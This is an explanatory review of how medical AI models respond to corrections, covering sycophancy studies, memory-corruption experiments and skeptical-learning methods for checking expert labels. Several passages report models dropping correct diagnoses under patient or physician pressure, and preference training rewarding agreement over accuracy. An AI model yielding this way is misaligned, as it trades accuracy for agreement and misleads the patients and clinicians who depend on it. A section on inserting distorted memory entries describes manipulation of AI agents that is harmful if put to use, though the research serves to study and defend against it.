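In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases in which a simulated patient repeated a belief about their diagnosis over three messages without reporting any new symptoms. The belief was correct, close to the correct diagnosis, unrelated to it, or about a disease the researchers had made up.

The models adopted a false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% of those where the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 10.7% of the close beliefs and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, but Gemma-3-27B did so half the time.

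A patient's pushback often changes a model's diagnosis even when the model doesn't adopt the patient's belief. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model switched to a third diagnosis that the patient hadn't suggested. When the patient only expressed mild doubt, without naming a disease, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average.

Some of those changes may have been improvements, because the models' first answers were often wrong on the harder of the two sets of cases. On the easier set, Manoranjan and colleagues found that when the patient's false belief was close to the correct diagnosis, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points over the conversation, depending on the model.

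### Claims with a physician's authority

A model has some reason to give more weight to a physician than to a patient, and to a senior physician than to a junior one. In the Singapore mammography study, consultants who disagreed with the software were right more often than junior residents who did. But anyone can type a claim of seniority, and the claim is not evidence about the patient.

Ping and colleagues used the same false claims for every stated profession, so their results isolate the effect of profession. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer after a challenge.

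| Model | User says they are a layperson | User says they are a physician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.33% | 0.50% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.87% | 5.08% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.35% | 8.53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.15% | 10.56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.78% | 20.81% |
| All five | 5.05% | 9.01% |

After accounting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimate that the odds of a model giving in to a wrong correction are 2.62 times as high when the correction is attributed to a physician as when it is attributed to a layperson. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The stated role made a large difference for two of the models and little for GPT-OSS-120B, so a developer would have to measure this effect for each model.

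These figures can't be compared directly with the 23.2% for patients. Manoranjan and colleagues used diagnostic cases and three rounds of pressure, while Ping and colleagues used general health questions and one challenge.

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) varies the seniority of a physician who gives the models a wrong answer. The correct answer was still the most common outcome, but the models adopted the physician's wrong answer more often when the physician was senior.

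Repeated pressure can have a much stronger effect. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents MED-STRESS, a test with 800 questions from four medical benchmarks. When a model answers correctly, it receives three increasingly forceful challenges, none with new clinical evidence. By the third, GPT-4o had abandoned 96.2% of its correct answers when the challenger was a simulated chief of medicine. It had abandoned 63.1% after plausible but wrong physiological arguments, 58.1% after suggestions that another answer was safer, and 16.2% when the user only asked it to check.

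A model's initial accuracy didn't predict what share of its correct answers it kept when challenged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept more of their correct answers. Across all types of pressure, GPT-4o kept 41.5% of its correct answers, while the most stable model kept 92.2% and Llama-3.1-8B kept 1.6%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models appear to be more resistant. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on ten patient records at five levels of pressure, one of which attributed the false claim to a doctor named in the record. Smaller models generally failed more often as the pressure rose. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 failed only occasionally.

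### A sound correction in a changed situation

Even a correct correction can lead to errors if the model keeps following it after the patient's condition changes. Suppose a model fails to recommend a blood thinner on a patient's first day in hospital, and a cardiologist rightly corrects it. On the second day, a falling blood count suggests internal bleeding. The correction is still in the model's input, so the model may keep recommending the drug.

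Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how seven AI systems respond to feedback on their errors. They replayed 300 cases in stages, so that each decision used only the evidence available at the time, though some systems ran on only part of the cases. At a system's first actionable error, they stopped and continued the case in several versions. In one, the system was told only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, it received a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors.

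| Result | After a bare rejection | After a correction with clinical content |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and the next decision defensible, with no potentially unsafe element | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The same clinical content written as ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors, so the format hardly mattered. New problems increased by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1), so this increase is much less certain than the benefit. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as potentially harmful. Ten annotators who judged the same 50 errors had a kappa of only 0.16.

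Few of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. Chen, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the systems carried a correction's assumptions forward after the evidence had changed. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a bare rejection. If the new problems were spread evenly over the cases, such claims affected about 6.3% of the corrected cases and 2.6% of the rejected ones. That difference would account for just over a third of the 10.5-point increase, so most of it must have other causes.

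In the audit, corrections with clinical content worked far better than bare rejections. A mistaken clinician can supply as much clinical content as a correct one, but the audit did not test wrong corrections.

### Wrong entries in memory

The cardiologist's correction went out of date in a day, but a saved note can stay in use much longer. *MSM-Mem* (2026), which presents a memory system for medical AI, warns that a wrong entry could amplify later errors. Evidence on how this happens comes from general-purpose systems.

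In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the memory of an AI agent that handled text and images. Distorting a stored fact raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a control. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record as evidence.

The damage depended mainly on what other evidence the agent could consult. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the distorted record was the only evidence, and by 10 when another record or the original image still supported the right answer. This suggests that hospital software should keep the original X-ray or report with the correction, not just a summary that says "vessel".

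*ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a false memory entry can be just as relevant, new and recent as a true one, and that it can affect every later answer for which the software retrieves it. Filtering the memory for relevance therefore doesn't solve the problem. The paper proposes checking whether the source text supports an entry before saving it. This makes sense for facts that a model has extracted from a document, but a clinician's correction may rest on an examination or an earlier scan that the document doesn't mention, so the check could reject a correct entry.

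Labelling entries by origin isn't enough either. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies agents that write to their own memory, reports that labelling entries changes the results only when the labels are related to whether the entries are true. A label such as "entered by a specialist" would therefore help only if specialists' entries were more accurate than the alternatives on the same cases. They may not be, because specialists make entries mostly where they disagree with the model.

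### Fine-tuning on one-sided feedback

Fine-tuning a model on corrections can teach it something none of the experts intended. In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) trained a model to screen medical articles for a review of research on causes of death. A larger model first read 3,833 articles and wrote out its reasoning about whether to include each one. It disagreed with the experts' verified decisions on 1,346. An expert wrote feedback on each of these, and the researchers trained the smaller model on the reasoning, the feedback and the verified decisions.

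Reviewing the disagreements also led the experts to change 114 of their original decisions. Without that review, the feedback would have supported those mistakes.

On 1,000 test articles, the trained model found 160 of the 166 eligible ones and wrongly included 119 others. A model trained only on the larger model's uncorrected reasoning also found 160 but wrongly included 325.

After training, the small model sometimes revised its reasoning before deciding. The results depended heavily on whether the article was eligible.

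| Error on test articles | Model revised its reasoning | Model didn't revise |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible article included | 3 of 271 (1%) | 116 of 563 (21%) |
| Eligible article excluded | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 155 (1%) |

The model excluded four eligible articles after revising, although it had first leaned towards including each of them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where most of the expert feedback had overturned an inclusion, so the model learned to associate revision with exclusion.

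The explanation is plausible, but it is based on 11 eligible articles and one training run. The articles that prompted revision may also have been harder. The models trained with and without the feedback each missed six articles, so the feedback didn't increase the total.

Even correct expert feedback could have this effect. The larger model included too many articles, so the experts mostly corrected inclusions. A chest X-ray model that raises many false alarms would have the same problem, because radiologists would mostly tell it to withdraw findings. A model trained on their replies could learn to withdraw a finding whenever it reconsiders one, even if the finding was right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding feedback that confirms correct inclusions. For the X-ray model, that would mean storing cases in which the radiologist agreed with a finding as well as those in which she dismissed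 one.

An earlier version of the method gave the larger model the verified decision and asked it to explain why it was right. The resulting small model wrongly included 178 articles, compared with 119 for the later version. The earlier version also used expert feedback on only 66 articles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revealing the answer. But revealing the answer would be risky if corrections were wrong, because the larger model would justify each mistake and the small model would train on that justification.

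### Wrong choices in preference training

In preference training, a clinician compares two replies and chooses the better one. A common method gives each reply a score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose reply $A$ is correct and $B$ is wrong, but clinicians choose $B$ in a share $h$ of comparisons. The scores that fit their choices best satisfy

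$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{1-h}{h}$$

If clinicians choose the wrong reply 5% of the time, the correct reply scores 2.9 points higher. At 20%, the difference falls to 1.4 points. If most of them share an outdated belief and choose the wrong reply 60% of the time, the wrong reply scores 0.4 points higher. As with ordinary labels, occasional errors reduce the correct reply's advantage, and a shared error can reverse it. Some of the choices will also be matters of opinion, given how often physicians disagreed with one another in HealthBench.

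Preference data can also teach sycophancy. Suppose a clinician is right in 90% of her messages to a model and always prefers the reply that agrees with her. Agreement then predicts all of her choices and correctness only 90% of them, so training favours agreement. Manoranjan and colleagues cite earlier research in which scoring models trained on human preferences rewarded sycophancy. The effect could extend to subjects the clinician never discussed, because a model can agree with a user on any subject. Having a clinician who didn't write the message choose between the replies could reduce the effect.

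### Resisting wrong corrections and accepting right ones

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test of resistance to wrong corrections, but clinicians couldn't correct its mistakes. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a distinction between regressive sycophancy, in which the model gives up a right answer for a wrong one, and progressive sycophancy, in which it moves to a right answer. Reducing regressive sycophancy can also reduce progressive sycophancy.

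Xiao and colleagues measured the trade-off between resisting wrong corrections and accepting valid ones. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which another model kept its correct diagnosis under pressure. This raised the share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B kept under pressure from 1.6% to 99.8%. Training on correct reasoning without the pressure raised it to only 6.4%. However, when a model trained to resist pressure gave a wrong answer and was shown valid evidence against it, it accepted the correction only 59.7% of the time. With a training method called DuET-PD, the model accepted 98.0% of such corrections but kept only 11.2% of its correct answers under pressure. With a third method, PBT, it accepted 78.4% and kept 61.4%.

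Which of these models is best depends on how often the corrections are wrong. Let $w$ be the share of corrections that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong corrections that the model resists, and $c$ the share of right corrections that it accepts. If either the model or the clinician is right in every disagreement, the final answer is right in a share

$$A=ws+(1-w)c$$

The table applies this to three of the values of $w$ calculated earlier for a hypothetical model and expert.

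| Corrections that are wrong | Trained for resistance | PBT | DuET-PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 65% | 76% | 86% |
| 32% | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| 72% | 89% | 66% | 36% |

The resistant model outperforms DuET-PD when more than about 30% of corrections are wrong. A developer needs to estimate that share to choose between them, and the better choice may change as the model improves.

The sum of $s$ and $c$ also measures how well a model distinguishes right corrections from wrong ones. A model that accepted 40% of all corrections regardless of their content would resist 60% of the wrong ones, so its sum would be 100%. The sum is 109% for DuET-PD, 140% for PBT and 160% for the model trained for resistance, which is therefore the best of the three by this measure.

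In these tests, the right corrections came with clinical evidence and the wrong ones did not, so a model could do well just by checking whether the message contained evidence. That check could fail in practice, where a radiologist may type only "vessel" for a right correction or write a careful paragraph for a wrong one. A fairer test would give reasons for both right and wrong corrections and match them in length, tone and the sender's stated role.

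## Questioning a correction before the model learns from it

A system can ask the expert to check a doubtful correction before the model trains on it, rather than accept or reject it outright. This method is called skeptical learning. Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, developed it for a phone app that asked students about their daily lives. The method could also work for clinicians' labels.

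### The suspicion score

For each case, the procedure has six steps:

1. The model gives a probability to every possible answer.
2. The expert gives her label.
3. The software computes a suspicion score, which is the gap between the probability the model gives its own answer and the probability it gives the expert's.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the software accepts the label. Otherwise, it shows the expert the model's answer and asks her to check hers.
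5. The expert changes her label or keeps it, and this second answer is final.
6. The software adds the case to the training data and updates the model.

Teso and Vergari (2022), in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs*, write the score as

$$S(x)=\max_y\,p_\theta(y\mid x)-p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the case and $\tilde y$ is the expert's label. Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a probability of 0.82 for pneumonia, 0.10 for heart failure and 0.08 for everything else. The expert changes the answer to heart failure. The score is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the software asks her to check. If the model had given pneumonia 0.50 and heart failure 0.35, the score would have been 0.15, and the software would have accepted her label.

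The score is zero when the expert agrees with the model, so skeptical learning never questions a wrong answer that anchoring led the expert to accept.

A score of 0.72 doesn't mean that the correction has a 72% chance of being wrong, because the score ignores how reliable the expert is. Suppose she recognises heart failure in 95% of the patients who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of the others. If the model is calibrated and her errors are independent of its errors, the chance that she is right is

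$$\frac{0.10\times0.95}{0.10\times0.95+0.90\times0.05}=68\%$$

So she is probably right, even though the score is well above the threshold. But about a third of such corrections would be wrong, which may be reason enough to question hers.

### Choosing the threshold

According to *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021), the best threshold for questioning a correction depends on how burdensome it is to ask compared with how harmful a wrong label is. In the heart failure example, 32% of the corrections are wrong. If a second look always revealed the mistake, it would be worthwhile whenever a wrong label was more than about three times as bad as the burden of a second look.

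On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives its own answer a probability of $p$ gives the expert's opposite answer $1-p$, so the score is $2p-1$. With a threshold of 0.5, the software questions a correction when $p$ is at least 0.75.

To see how the threshold works, imagine 10,000 X-rays. A calibrated model is 60% sure of its answer on 1,000 of them, 80% sure on 2,000 and 98% sure on 7,000. The expert is right 95% of the time in each group. She makes 453 wrong corrections and 893 right ones.

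| Threshold | Wrong corrections questioned | Wrong corrections missed | Right corrections questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every disagreement) | 453 | 0 | 893 |
| 0.5 | 423 | 30 | 513 |
| 0.9 | 343 | 110 | 133 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 saves the expert 380 needless questions but lets 80 more wrong corrections through.

The method is weakest on cases where neither the model nor the expert is reliable, and the example understates this weakness because it assumes that the expert is equally accurate on every group. X-rays that are hard for the model are probably hard for her too. If she were right only 80% of the time on the hardest 1,000, a threshold of 0.5 would miss 120 wrong corrections instead of 30.

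### From staged trust to conflicting examples

Zeni and colleagues' software starts by prompting the user for every label and accepting each one without challenge. Once the model is confident enough, the software starts to challenge labels, and eventually it prompts the user only about unclear cases. It also stores general knowledge, such as the fact that a professor's office is part of the university, so that it doesn't treat "office" and "university" as conflicting labels. A medical version would need to store similar facts, such as that bacterial pneumonia is a type of pneumonia.

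This version compares the model's reliability with the user's instead of using the score above. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes reliability as a track record, the share of a person's or model's proposed labels that became final. Because the user's refusal settles a dispute, a user who rejects every challenge has a perfect record even if their labels are wrong. A hospital could avoid this by counting only labels that a biopsy or follow-up had confirmed or refuted.

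Wanyi Zhang's *Personal Context Recognition via Skeptical Learning* (2019) reports that the method raised the model's F1 from 0.26 to 0.34. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The improvement is substantial, but 0.34 is still a poor score.

The original software used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, point out that random forests can be very confident about cases unlike any they have trained on. Such a model may stop requesting the labels it needs most, or keep challenging a user who is usually right. The researchers replaced it with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as cases become less like its training data. When the model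 and the user disagree, the new version challenges the user with probability

$$\gamma=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's score for its own answer minus its score for the user's, and $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty. The function $\Phi$ turns the ratio $\delta/\sigma$ into the probability that the software challenges the user, which is 50% when the two scores are equal. If $\delta$ is 0.6, the software challenges the user 98% of the time on a familiar case with $\sigma=0.3$, and 73% of the time on an unfamiliar one with $\sigma=1$.

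This is an improvement, but $\gamma$ can't fall below 50%, because the model's own answer always has the highest score. A specialist who labels a disease the model was never trained on would still be challenged at least half the time.

The researchers tested both versions on artificial data with six categories and simulated users who gave wrong labels 10% or 40% of the time. The original did about 5% better when the error rate was 10% and the categories arrived in random order. In the other conditions it failed, either by requesting nearly every label or by becoming overconfident and requesting too few. The Gaussian-process version worked in every condition.

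Both versions check only new labels, so a wrong label that gets through stays in the training data. Teso and colleagues' program, CINCER, also questions an older label. When a new label looks suspicious, the program finds the training case that most supports the model's answer. In principle, this is the case $k$ that maximises

$$P(\tilde y\mid x;\theta^{-k})-P(\tilde y\mid x;\theta)$$

where $\theta^{-k}$ are the parameters the model would have if it had trained without case $k$. Retraining the model once for every stored case would take too long, so the program estimates the effect mathematically. It considers only cases whose label matches the model's answer.

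Suppose a radiologist labels a spot as a nodule, but the model classifies it as a vessel. The program shows her an earlier X-ray labelled "vessel". If that label is right, she may realise that her new one is wrong. If the earlier spot was a nodule, she can correct the old label, which contributed to the model's wrong answer.

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five public datasets, including one on breast tumours in 569 patients, after changing 20% of the training labels at random. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more labels than versions that didn't relabel the older cases. It generally detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for other methods. The two labels it questioned were both correct only about 5% of the time.

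Random errors are the easiest for this method to catch, because a wrong label usually has correctly labelled cases around it. But if a hospital's radiologists regularly mistake small nodules for vessels, the older case may contain the same mistake, and the radiologist may confirm both labels. For such systematic errors, Teso and colleagues suggest examining groups of older cases together.

### A trial with real users

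Many tests of skeptical learning used simulated users, but Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tried it with students at the University of Trento over four weeks in *Help the machine to help you*. The labels were everyday locations, such as home, university or travelling, and were not medical. Of the 77 students who installed the app, 58 supplied sensor data and answers.

For the first week, the app asked the students every half hour where they were, and the software accepted every answer. For the next two weeks, it also sent challenges, which showed the model's answer for an earlier time and asked whether it was correct. It sent these together at seven each evening to avoid interrupting the students repeatedly.

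On most days, the students left more than half of the challenges unanswered. When they did answer, they accepted the model's label 25% of the time, kept their original label 60%, and chose a third label 15%.

The final model was no more accurate than one trained without challenges. Bontempelli and colleagues attribute this to students who labelled consistently, to unanswered questions and to missing sensor data. They also suspect that some students rejected the model's answers out of frustration.

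The comparison used the students' labels as the truth, so a model that reproduced their mistakes would look accurate. Accepting a challenge also doesn't prove that the model was right. The trial is therefore better evidence about how people respond to challenges than about how many errors the challenges remove.

Hospitals would probably have the same trouble getting answers. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians left most results unrated, even though rating a result takes less effort than reconsidering a diagnosis. A developer who treats an unanswered question as confirmation would train the model on the corrections that looked most doubtful. Leaving those corrections out of training until someone answers is safer, but it delays learning from the experts who were right.

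### Doctors who reconsidered their answers

Doctors can find their own mistakes by reviewing their disagreements with a model, as a bone-marrow project shows. In *Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network* (2020), Mori, Kaji and colleagues trained a model to recognise neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, with too few granules. This abnormality can be a sign of myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease of the blood-forming cells. Two specialists discussed 1,797 cell images and graded each abnormality from 0 to 3.

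When the researchers examined the model's errors, they noticed that some of its answers were right and the doctors' labels were wrong. They gave the doctors a list of the disputed images with the model's output. The doctors decided whether they or the model had made each mistake and corrected their labels, and the engineers adjusted and retrained the model. The paper reports five rounds of this in its methods section but three in its results section.

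The doctors changed over 10% of the labels that the model had flagged as possibly wrong. The number of cells they graded as having too few granules rose from 125 to 134. Each review took a few minutes, whereas adjusting the model could take days.

A model can expose mistakes in the labels it was trained on, partly because the researchers trained on four-fifths of the images at a time and tested on the rest. A model tested on an image it has already trained on may repeat the doctor's label, and the suspicion score will then be close to zero.

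It is less clear how many of the changes were improvements. The doctors worked together and saw the model's output, and Mori and colleagues acknowledge that the review was not independent. This diagnosis also has no gold standard. The model's final accuracy was 97.2%, while grading every cell as normal would have been right for 92.5% of the images. The researchers measured the model's accuracy against labels that it had helped to change, so part of any gain could come from doctors coming to agree with the model.

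Another small experiment shows how much a doctor's diagnoses can change after he sees a model's. A lung specialist diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing among eight diseases, and then saw the model's diagnoses. On his own, he was right on 15% of the images, compared with 60% for the model. After seeing its answers, he changed seven diagnoses and was right on 25%. In a second session with new images, the software also showed the model's probabilities. He changed 12 diagnoses, and his accuracy rose from 20% to 40%.

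The probabilities may have helped him judge when to trust the model, but the images also differed between sessions. Even in the better session, at least four of his 12 changes ended in a wrong answer. The researchers had mostly picked images on which the model did well, so agreeing with it was usually right. One specialist's 40 readings can't show whether he would have kept his right answers when the model was wrong.

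A larger study, *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (Cha, 2025), tested a different kind of feedback on 127 doctors, none of them radiology specialists. One group sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and the other distinguished pneumonia from oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. In each of four rounds, the doctors studied seven images from the model's training data for 12 seconds each. About half saw the correct labels, and the others saw the images alone. Each doctor then labelled 30 new images, and a small neural network retrained on those labels.

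By the last round, the doctors who saw the correct labels were more accurate than the others, by 0.77 standard deviations on the first task and 1.01 on the second. The models trained on their labels also performed better, by 0.55 and 1.02 standard deviations. The models in the two groups had performed about equally well before the doctors began.

The study suggests that a few verified examples can reduce errors a doctor makes because she doesn't know something. Asking her to look again can catch a slip, but it wouldn't fix those errors. This depends on the examples being right, and the experiment didn't include wrong ones. It also didn't test skeptical learning, because the software never challenged an individual answer.

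### When the model is wrong

If the model is overconfident, the software questions too many valid corrections. In the example with 10,000 X-rays, suppose the model assigns 98% confidence to the 2,000 answers that are right only 80% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, the software then questions 513 valid corrections instead of 133, and the expert may reasonably start to ignore its questions.

Teso and Vergari note that a common type of output layer in neural networks has repeatedly produced poorly calibrated probabilities. A developer can check calibration on cases with a reference standard, where about 98% of the answers given a probability of 98% should be right. The developer should also check unusual groups separately. Among the children with brittle bones, the radiologists were usually right when they disagreed with the fracture software, so a confident model would mostly have challenged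 correct experts.

The same output layer treats findings as unrelated, which can hide how implausible a label is. Suppose an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs always occur together in some group of patients, and the model gives each finding a probability of 60%. An expert reports an enlarged heart without fluid. If the model treats the findings as independent, it gives "both" 36% and her answer 24%, a score of only 0.12. A model that represented the connection would give "both" 60% and her answer 0%, so the score would be 0.60. Teso and Vergari propose a class of models that can represent such connections and still compute the score exactly and quickly.

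Errors the model has already learned are harder to deal with because they change the score itself. Suppose 90% of the spots in a group of similar ones are nodules. If experts have already labelled some of those nodules as normal, the model's output falls in proportion to the share mislabelled, as it does with any one-sided labelling error. The table shows how the scores for the next such spot change.

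| Earlier nodules labelled "normal" | Model's probability of a nodule | Score if the expert answers "normal" | Score if the expert answers "nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 30% | 63% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 60% | 36% | 0 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software stops flagging corrections to "normal" once experts have missed about a sixth of the earlier nodules. When they have missed 80%, it accepts every new mistake and flags radiologists' correct reports of nodules.

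CINCER could help at that point by showing her one of the older nodules labelled "normal". But if she had labelled that image herself, she might repeat the mistake. Changing the model's answer would also take many such corrections, and a radiologist would have to disagree with both the model and her colleagues to make the first one.

### When a challenge changes a right answer

The simulations of skeptical learning mostly left out the risk that experts will abandon a correct label when challenged. In Bontempelli and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a simulated user could fail to fix a wrong label but could never abandon a right one. Bontempelli and colleagues report that Zeni and colleagues' simulated user always answered a challenge correctly. The studies of anchoring suggest that real experts do abandon right answers.

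Whether challenges reduce errors overall depends on three quantities. Let $w$ be the share of questioned corrections that are wrong, $f$ the share of those that the expert fixes, and $g$ the share of right corrections that she abandons. Challenges reduce the number of wrong labels if

$$wf>(1-w)g$$

In the example with 10,000 X-rays, questioning every disagreement helps only if the expert fixes wrong corrections at about twice the rate at which she abandons right ones. With a threshold of 0.5, she has to fix wrong corrections at 1.2 times that rate. With a threshold of 0.9, questioning helps even if she fixes them at less than half that rate. A higher threshold is therefore safer if experts are easily persuaded, provided the model is calibrated. With the overconfident model, a threshold of 0.9 is no safer than 0.5.

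One remedy is a blind second look. After a delay, the software shows the expert the case again without the model's answer or her earlier label. It should also repeat some cases whose labels are not in doubt, because otherwise seeing a case again would hint that she had made a mistake.

Suppose the software questions 936 corrections at a threshold of 0.5, and 423 of them are wrong. If all the errors were slips and the expert had a 5% chance of making one on a blind second look, only about 47 of her new labels would be wrong. If all the errors came from outdated knowledge, she would repeat all 423. A second look by the same person therefore removes most slips, but a second reader or the patient's outcome is more useful for finding errors caused by outdated knowledge.

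The students, the bone-marrow specialists and the lung specialist all saw the model's answer when they reconsidered their own, so their results don't show how well a blind second look would work. Pathologists often fail to repeat their own diagnoses of atypia, so a changed label may be no better than the first on borderline cases. When the two labels differ, the developer can keep the case out of training until there is better evidence.

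In some of the unquestioned cases in the mix, the expert will have originally accepted the model's answer, which gave the case a suspicion score of zero. If she gives a different answer when she can't see the model's, she may have accepted a mistake the first time.

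## Comparing experts with one another and with patient outcomes

When an expert has learned an outdated rule, a colleague who learned a different one can catch her mistakes. If everyone in the department learned the same rule, only outside evidence, such as a biopsy or what later happens to the patient, can show that it is wrong.

### Eleven consultants and the same 60 records

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied how much a model depends on whose labels it learns from. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record held six values from a single hour: adrenaline dose, noradrenaline dose, oxygen supplied, blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate. The researchers trained a separate random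 forest on each consultant's grades, so the 11 models differed only in whose grades they were trained on.

Agreement was limited even in Glasgow, with a kappa of 0.383. The researchers then ran the models on 2,600 records from an intensive-care unit in Bern. Half came from patients who left the unit alive within the next hour, and half from patients who died in that hour. Kappa fell to 0.236, with a range of −0.01 to 0.48 across pairs of models.

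The researchers scored a model's grade as correct if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died, and scored any grade in between as wrong. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants was right on only 25.4% of the records.

Sylolypavan and colleagues got a better result by first measuring how learnable each consultant's grades were. They trained a model on four-fifths of a consultant's grades, tested how well it predicted the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted all 60. The models predicted between 50% and 77% of the grades correctly, depending on the consultant. A model trained on the majority vote of the three consultants with the most learnable grades was right on 43.8% of the Bern records. The researchers therefore recommend testing learnability before forming a consensus.

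By the study's own figures, a model that graded every patient A would have scored 50%, better than the selected consensus and about level with the best individual model (50.1%). The scoring also penalises anyone who uses the middle grades, so the selected consensus may have won partly because it used A more often.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers averaged the grades from five hourly records for each of 1,064 Bern patients. Under a strict rule, which predicted discharge only if every hour was graded A, the selected consensus was right on 374 patients and the full majority on 187. Under a lenient rule, which predicted discharge for an average of C or better and death for an average of D or worse, the selected consensus was right on 480 patients and the full majority on 473, and eight of the 11 individual models beat both. The best of these models was trained on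 grades from the consultant whose grades were the least learnable in the first experiment.

The selection also used very little data. The models correctly predicted 42 of 60 grades for the last consultant included and 39 for the first one left out.

### Learnable but wrong

Learnability measures how consistently an expert applies a rule that the model can express, so it can identify an expert who labels carelessly but not one who is consistently wrong. A consultant who grades every patient A is perfectly learnable, and so is one who has applied the same outdated threshold for twenty years. A good expert can also score poorly if their reasoning is too complex for a model to learn from 60 examples.

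The model trained on the most learnable grades recognised 970 of the 1,300 discharges but only 7 of the 1,300 deaths. This is weak evidence against the consultant who gave those grades, because only one of the 60 patients got an E, which left the model almost no examples of that grade to learn from. The consultants were also grading severity, not predicting death within the hour. The researchers couldn't check the grades against the Glasgow patients' outcomes, because they had no record of them and couldn't recover them after anonymisation.

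### What kappa measures

Two people who call nearly every X-ray normal will agree on most of them even if neither looks at the images. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each answer.

Correcting for chance can make good agreement look poor. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had pairs of medical experts judge whether 114 passages from chatbots' medical answers contained an error. The experts agreed on 92 passages, or 81%. But most of the passages had been chosen because earlier reviewers disagreed about them, and the experts called about 89% of them erroneous. At that rate, chance alone would produce 80% agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.05.

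Kappa also changes with how common a disease is, as Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Suppose two radiologists each find 90% of nodules and correctly clear 90% of X-rays without nodules, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of X-rays however common nodules are. But kappa is 0.64 if half of the X-rays show a nodule and 0.12 if 2% do, even though the radiologists are equally accurate in both cases.

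A high kappa can be misleading too. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from their written reports alone. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.94) on which reports described consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material. The same radiologists also labelled the images without the reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. Kappa between the report labels and these image labels was about 0.22. One radiologist labelled 148 reports as describing consolidation, and the image labels did not confirm it in 93 of those cases.

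Neither set is obviously right. The doctors who wrote the reports could use the patients' histories, which the image readers didn't have. The 0.94 shows that the reports were easy to interpret, but they could still have been wrong.

### Majority vote

A common way to combine experts' answers is to take the most common or the middle one. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge the urgency of a patient's condition, had five emergency physicians rate each case and used the central rating as the label. If three experts each err on 10% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for five experts.

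Experts' answers may not be independent if they all see the model's answer first, because they may anchor on it and make the same mistake. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each patient in the main group to two of four oncologists, who saw no model output.

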